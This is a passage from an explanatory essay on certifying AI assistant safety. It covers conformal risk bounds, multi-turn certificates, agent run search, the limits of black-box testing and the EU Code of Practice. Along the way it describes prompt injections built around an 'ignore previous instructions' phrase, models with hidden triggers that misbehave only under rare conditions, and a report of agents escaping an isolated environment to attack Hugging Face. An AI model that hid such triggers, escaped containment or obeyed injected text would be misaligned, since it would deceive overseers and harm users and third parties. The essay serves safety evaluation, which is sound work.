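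Criminals can get around such a rule by stealing access. Anthropic describes an attacker who spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model. Several people with genuine documents can also share the answers they receive, and one person can collect answers from several companies. An identity check can show that two accounts belong to the same person, but not that two people are working together.

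Authorisation limits who can obtain the riskiest help. OpenAI's trusted-access programme places fewer restrictions on verified security workers, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that higher levels of verification unlock more powerful capabilities. This can help with divided tasks by making legitimate users easier to recognise as a group, as in the favourable case above. Authorisation works less well when the parts of a task are so ordinary that almost anyone might need them.

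Both measures require people to give up some privacy. Anthropic asks for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry, but a spokesperson said the new policy affected only a small subset of flagged accounts, whose users could appeal.

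Verification may also bring more surveillance. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, a newsletter critical of identity checks, writes that organisations in Anthropic's expanded programme for security work must let the company retain their data to watch for misuse. Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. These could let people prove they hold only one account without revealing who they are.

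Monitoring across accounts reduces privacy even when the service doesn't collect identity documents, because it must store and compare strangers' conversations. The service may then refuse a customer partly because of what other people wrote. That decision would be hard to appeal, since the service couldn't show the customer those messages.

Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders who lost their Claude accounts after identity checks, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Nobody has established that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension.

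Governments can also decide who counts as authorised. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, but said this approval process shouldn't become the long-term default. Such broad restrictions exclude far more legitimate users than attackers.

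### Defences where the harm happens

Some defences work without linking accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and they can check the link that the attacker never gave the model.

The bank could likewise delay a customer's first transfer to a new recipient by a day. A customer who has read her passcode out to a fraudster would then have time to notice and call the bank. The delay helps whether the fraudster used one account with the assistant, twenty accounts or no AI at all. It also inconveniences honest customers who need to pay a new recipient the same day, for example to put down a deposit on a flat.

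## What a safety certificate can cover

Suppose the bank assures a regulator in writing that its assistant is 99.9 percent safe. The figure could refer to answers, conversations, customers or days of operation. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe and a typical conversation has twenty answers, up to 2 percent of conversations could contain an unsafe answer. A useful certificate therefore has to specify its unit, the conditions under which the bound holds and the level of confidence in it.

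### A bound on the average answer

Conformal methods are statistical techniques that use past cases with known outcomes to limit errors in new ones. They assume very little about the model. They mainly assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so that any new case could just as easily have been among the old.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply this idea to harmful text. A guardrail model, which is a model trained to recognise unsafe text, gives each answer a risk between 0 and 1. The bank would run its assistant on a set of test prompts, take the average risk, and calculate an upper limit r̂ for the average over all prompts of that kind:

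P(average risk ≤ r̂) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the chance of drawing test prompts so unrepresentative that the limit is wrong. With 1,000 prompts, an average risk of 2 percent and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a limit of just over 3 percent. The argument behind the theorem covers only the average risk, although the theorem as printed seems to cover each answer, so some answers may be much riskier than r̂.

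Kang and colleagues tested the method on Llama models, using harmful requests with added text designed to defeat refusals. Their system checks each claim in an answer as the model writes it, and when the guardrail flags a claim, the system erases it and generates another. When the target was 10 percent, every certified setting stayed below it.

The bound applies to the guardrail's scores, which may differ from actual harm. If the guardrail rates a politely worded passcode-theft script as safe, the script adds almost nothing to the average, and the bound still holds.

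### How conformal bounds fail

Some conformal guarantees are weaker than they look because they hold only on average. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that its bound is an average over all the calibration sets (sets of past cases) that might have been drawn. Suppose ten banks each calibrate an assistant to a target risk of 1 percent. Nine could end up with a true risk of 0.5 percent and the tenth with 5.5 percent, and the average would still be 1 percent. The formula in *C-SafeGen* is stronger because it limits each bank's chance of ending up with a risk as far above the target as the tenth's.

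Even the stronger kind depends on new cases resembling the old. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text, where a system can decline whenever its confidence is low. When the confidence threshold was set on one dataset and used on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. A monitor that learned the right answer after every case correctly withheld certification in all 16 tests. The bank could use such a monitor for account numbers, which it can look up, but it rarely finds out whether advice did harm.

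*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that uses social pressure to change a model's answers while the questions stay the same. The usual correction for changed conditions gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones, so it can't help when the questions haven't changed.

The order of the cases can matter too. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) arranged medical and mathematical questions into 16 deliberately difficult sequences. Standard conformal risk control declined every question in nine of them and exceeded its limit in four of the other seven. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but it also declined every question in nine sequences.

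A certificate should therefore include the rate at which the system declines. Kotte calculates a minimum. If the error rate without declining is μ and the target is α, then

share of cases declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

The bank's assistant could meet any error target by declining every document. If it extracts the wrong account number from 5 percent of documents and the target is 1 percent, it has to decline at least 4 percent of documents. This minimum assumes a confidence score that ranks every error below every correct extraction, and a real score will require declining more.

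An overall bound can also hide a failure in the part of an action that matters most. In a payment instruction, for example, an error in the recipient's account field is far worse than one in the reference field. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) compared one threshold for a whole tool call with separate thresholds for different kinds of field. When the attacks and models changed, the single threshold met the limits 42.5 percentage points less often. Separate thresholds stopped every attack in that test, but their rate of unnecessary intervention was 30.6 percent.

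### A bound on a whole conversation

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define a certificate for a conversation of k turns. It is the lowest probability, over all permitted attackers, that every turn stays safe:

ρₖ = minimum over attackers of P(turns 1 to k are all safe)

The attacker can read each reply before choosing the next message. If each turn has at least a probability p of staying safe, whatever has happened before, then the probability ρₖ that all k turns stay safe is at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this guarantees only about an 8 percent chance that all fifty turns of a fifty-turn conversation stay safe.

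To get a better bound, Liu and colleagues group similar conversation histories and estimate separately how safe a turn is when the conversation stays within a group and when it moves to another. Suppose a turn is at least 98 percent safe within a group and 70 percent safe during a move, and an attacker can force only three moves in twenty turns. The chance that all twenty turns are safe is then at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.70³, or about 24 percent. Treating every turn as a move would lower the bound to 0.70²⁰, which is less than 0.1 percent. The gain disappears if the attacker can force a move at every turn.

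A second part of the method, which replaces p with β, is less convincing. β is a lower limit on the probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps most of the conversation's distance from unsafe territory. The paper presents βᵏ as an improvement whenever β is greater than p, but its own definitions rule that out, because a turn can't be more likely to stay safe and keep that distance than to stay safe. The paper reports a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78 for one Llama model, a difference that must come from how they were estimated.

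The table lists some published bounds. The last column shows how often conversations stayed safe when an attacker gradually escalated from harmless requests.

| Model | Turns | Bound from multiplying | Bound from the new method | Stayed safe in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 42% | 51% | 74% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

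These are old models, and a certificate that allows 45 percent of five-turn conversations to fail would not satisfy a regulator. To promise 90 percent safety over fifty turns by multiplying the per-turn rates, the bank would need each turn to be about 99.8 percent safe.

The formal guarantee is also much narrower than the last column suggests. It covers attackers who change a reference message by at most five characters, whereas gradual escalation uses new messages. The tests never contradicted the bound, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues took 100 samples per group, which can't establish a worst case over every possible message. They also formed the groups from ordinary safe conversations, so an attacker may lead the model somewhere that no group represents.

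### Searching an agent's possible runs

For an agent, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching through the runs it could produce instead of sampling a few. Their tool, BOA, works on one exact configuration, made up of the model, its sampling settings, the prompt, the tools and their environment, and the judge that decides what is unsafe. The user also chooses a likelihood budget, which excludes runs that are far less probable than a typical run of the same length. The safety score is

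S = (total probability of safe runs within the budget) / (total probability of all runs within the budget)

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent for a refund. The runs within the budget have a total probability of 0.98, with 0.90 safe and 0.08 unsafe, so S is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The search leaves out the runs that make up the remaining 0.02. The true probability of a safe run is therefore between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on whether those runs are safe.

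A perfect score is informative here because the budget covers nearly all the probability. If it covered only half, the agent could get a perfect score and still misbehave half the time. A report of the score therefore needs to include the share of probability it covers. This matters most for long runs, where the probability is spread over a vast number of possible runs.

In principle, a completed search can prove that no unsafe run exists within the budget, if the judge is right and the test environment behaves like the real one. Lin and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per prompt in their experiments. When BOA runs out of budget on a branch, it estimates the rest from sampled continuations, so the published scores are estimates rather than proofs.

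Average scores are still more revealing than a single test. On prompts where all four models had behaved safely under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-70B had an average score of only 0.88. Small changes to the configuration also had large effects. Lin and colleagues took seven prompt injections and removed the sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The average score of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.42 to 0.09, perhaps because models have learned to resist prompts containing that sentence. A certificate based on the original wording would not have predicted the score on the new one.

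### What passed tests leave open

The claim a regulator would most like to see is that the assistant never does a certain thing, whatever the input and however long it runs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write this as

for every input x and every number of steps s, program P has not committed a violation

A list of passed tests can establish this only if the list is known to include every case. A real computer has finitely many states, so a complete list exists in principle, but it is far too long for anyone to check.

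A proof can sometimes show that a rule always holds when tests can't. Suppose the bank's assistant must send nothing to an outside address after opening a customer's file. Like the earlier monitor for credentials, a program can enforce this rule by recording a single fact, whether the assistant has opened a file, and blocking every outgoing message once it has. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that remains true at every step. The invariant here is that the record is correct and no forbidden message has gone out. This is true at the start, when the assistant has opened and sent nothing. No step can make it false, because opening a file updates the record and the program blocks any later message. The rule therefore holds for runs of any length, even if the model is trying to break it.

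The proof covers the blocking program and assumes that every outgoing message passes through it. Kang and Kim describe how that kind of assumption failed in July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment for its agents, but the agents escaped through the component that fetched software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof also needs an exact definition of the violation, which the bank can give for "sends a message" but would struggle to give for "leads a customer into ruin".

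Tests can mislead even as a guide to average risk. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models that behave badly only under a condition that is rare in testing and common in use. Suppose the bank's assistant gives out passcode-theft scripts only when a fraudster asks in Maltese. Such requests make up one in 100,000 test questions, but a tenth of all questions after the bank opens in Malta (an unrealistically high share, chosen to keep the numbers simple). A test with 10,000 questions has a 90 percent chance of including none of them. The bank would then put the failure rate below about 0.03 percent, when it is 10 percent.

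Srivastava proves that no cleverer analysis of the same test results can solve this. If ε is the share of test questions that trigger the fault, δ the share in use, L the extra harm when it happens and m the number of tests, then any method of estimation has, for some model, an average error of at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

For the Maltese example, with L = 1, that is about 2.3 percentage points. A tester who chooses the questions could try Maltese, but Srivastava also shows that a trigger can be hidden so well that choosing questions is no better than guessing. In that construction the trigger is equally rare in use, so the missed risk is small. The worst case is a secret trigger that someone knows and uses after release, like the password in the contest on deliberate underperformance. The bank needs evidence from actual use or from inside the model to reduce these risks.

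### When safe replies don't add up to a safe conversation

A certificate for each reply doesn't automatically become one for the conversation, since harm can build up from replies that each pass.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this gap directly. They propose an AI that predicts events without pursuing goals of its own, together with a guardrail that withholds any prediction whose release would make a specified harm too much more likely. They measure the increase in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the harm. The guardrail's rule for one release is

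log-odds of harm if released − log-odds if withheld < α

The requirement for the whole deployment is

log-odds of harm under the guardrail's full policy − log-odds if the system never answers ≤ A

According to the paper, the second condition doesn't follow from the first. Many releases that are each acceptable on their own could combine into a larger effect, so a developer has to either check the second condition for the whole deployment or assume it holds.

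Suppose α is 0.1 and each of forty replies in the mortgage conversation raises the log-odds of ruin by 0.05. Every reply passes, but if the increases add up, they total 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 140.

The bank could guarantee a total increase of at most 0.5 by allowing each of the forty replies to add at most 0.0125. This works only if the combined effect never exceeds the sum of the separate effects, which is the composition condition the bank would have to establish. That condition might fail if, for example, praise for the customer's judgment in one reply makes her much more receptive to a risky suggestion in another. The bank would also need to cap the number of replies or keep a running total, like the one that kept the calendar agent within its disclosure limit. Bengio and colleagues mention several such schemes and leave them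 to future work.

### The EU's Code of Practice

European law starts from the model rather than individual answers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code's safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

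The chapter's text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of these models "and not AI systems". The company whose model runs the bank's assistant may therefore have duties under the chapter, but the bank doesn't acquire them just by putting the assistant on its website. Signatories commit to a written framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable. The law firm Kennedys explains that the framework should cover models in development, on the market or in use, and that signatories should complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Signatories continue to evaluate the model throughout its life, and they recognise the importance of continually assessing whether their safeguards work.

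The main duty is to manage a model's risks over time. A single harmful answer or a measured failure rate can be evidence about those risks, but a low failure rate on a test set doesn't fulfill the duty. A certificate issued on the day of release doesn't fulfill it either, because evaluation has to continue.

The text also expects signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. If "conclusively" is taken literally, no finite set of passed tests could meet that standard for a claim about all inputs. Regulators will presumably accept less than mathematical proof, but a developer that relies on a simple benchmark would struggle to use this exception.

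According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models or recall them. Before enforcement began, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

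### A certificate for the bank's assistant

A certificate for the bank's own product would be separate from any of this. Suppose the bank has tested its assistant on real customers' questions and against an automated attacker, and has proved that the blocking program works. It found no failures. With invented figures, it could honestly sign the following:

> 1. This certificate covers version 4.2 of the website assistant, with the system prompt, tools, sampling settings and output filter in use on 1 November 2026. It lapses when any of these changes, or on 31 January 2027 at the latest.
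>
> 2. **Single answers.** The testers drew 3,000 questions at random from those that customers asked in September and October 2026, and generated one answer to each. The judge found no passcode-theft script and no disclosure of a police report. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1.2 in 1,000 answers to questions from the same population contain either.
>
> 3. **Conversations.** The testers ran 300 separate conversations of twenty replies with an automated attacker that adapted to the assistant. The judge found no passcode-theft script. With 95 percent confidence, this attacker obtains such a script in fewer than 1.2 percent of these conversations. Other attackers may do better.
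>
> 4. Items 2 and 3 assume that the judge misses no more than 10 percent of the answers or conversations that contain a failure. Both limits hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.
>
> 5. **Outgoing messages.** In a run of any length, the assistant sends nothing to an outside address after opening a customer's file. The proof of this assumes that every outgoing message passes through the blocking program and that the program detects every opened file.
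>
> 6. This certificate does not cover gradual harm from replies that each pass the judge, unequal treatment of customers, tasks divided among several accounts, or conversations longer than twenty replies, because the bank has no evidence that would support a limit on any of them.
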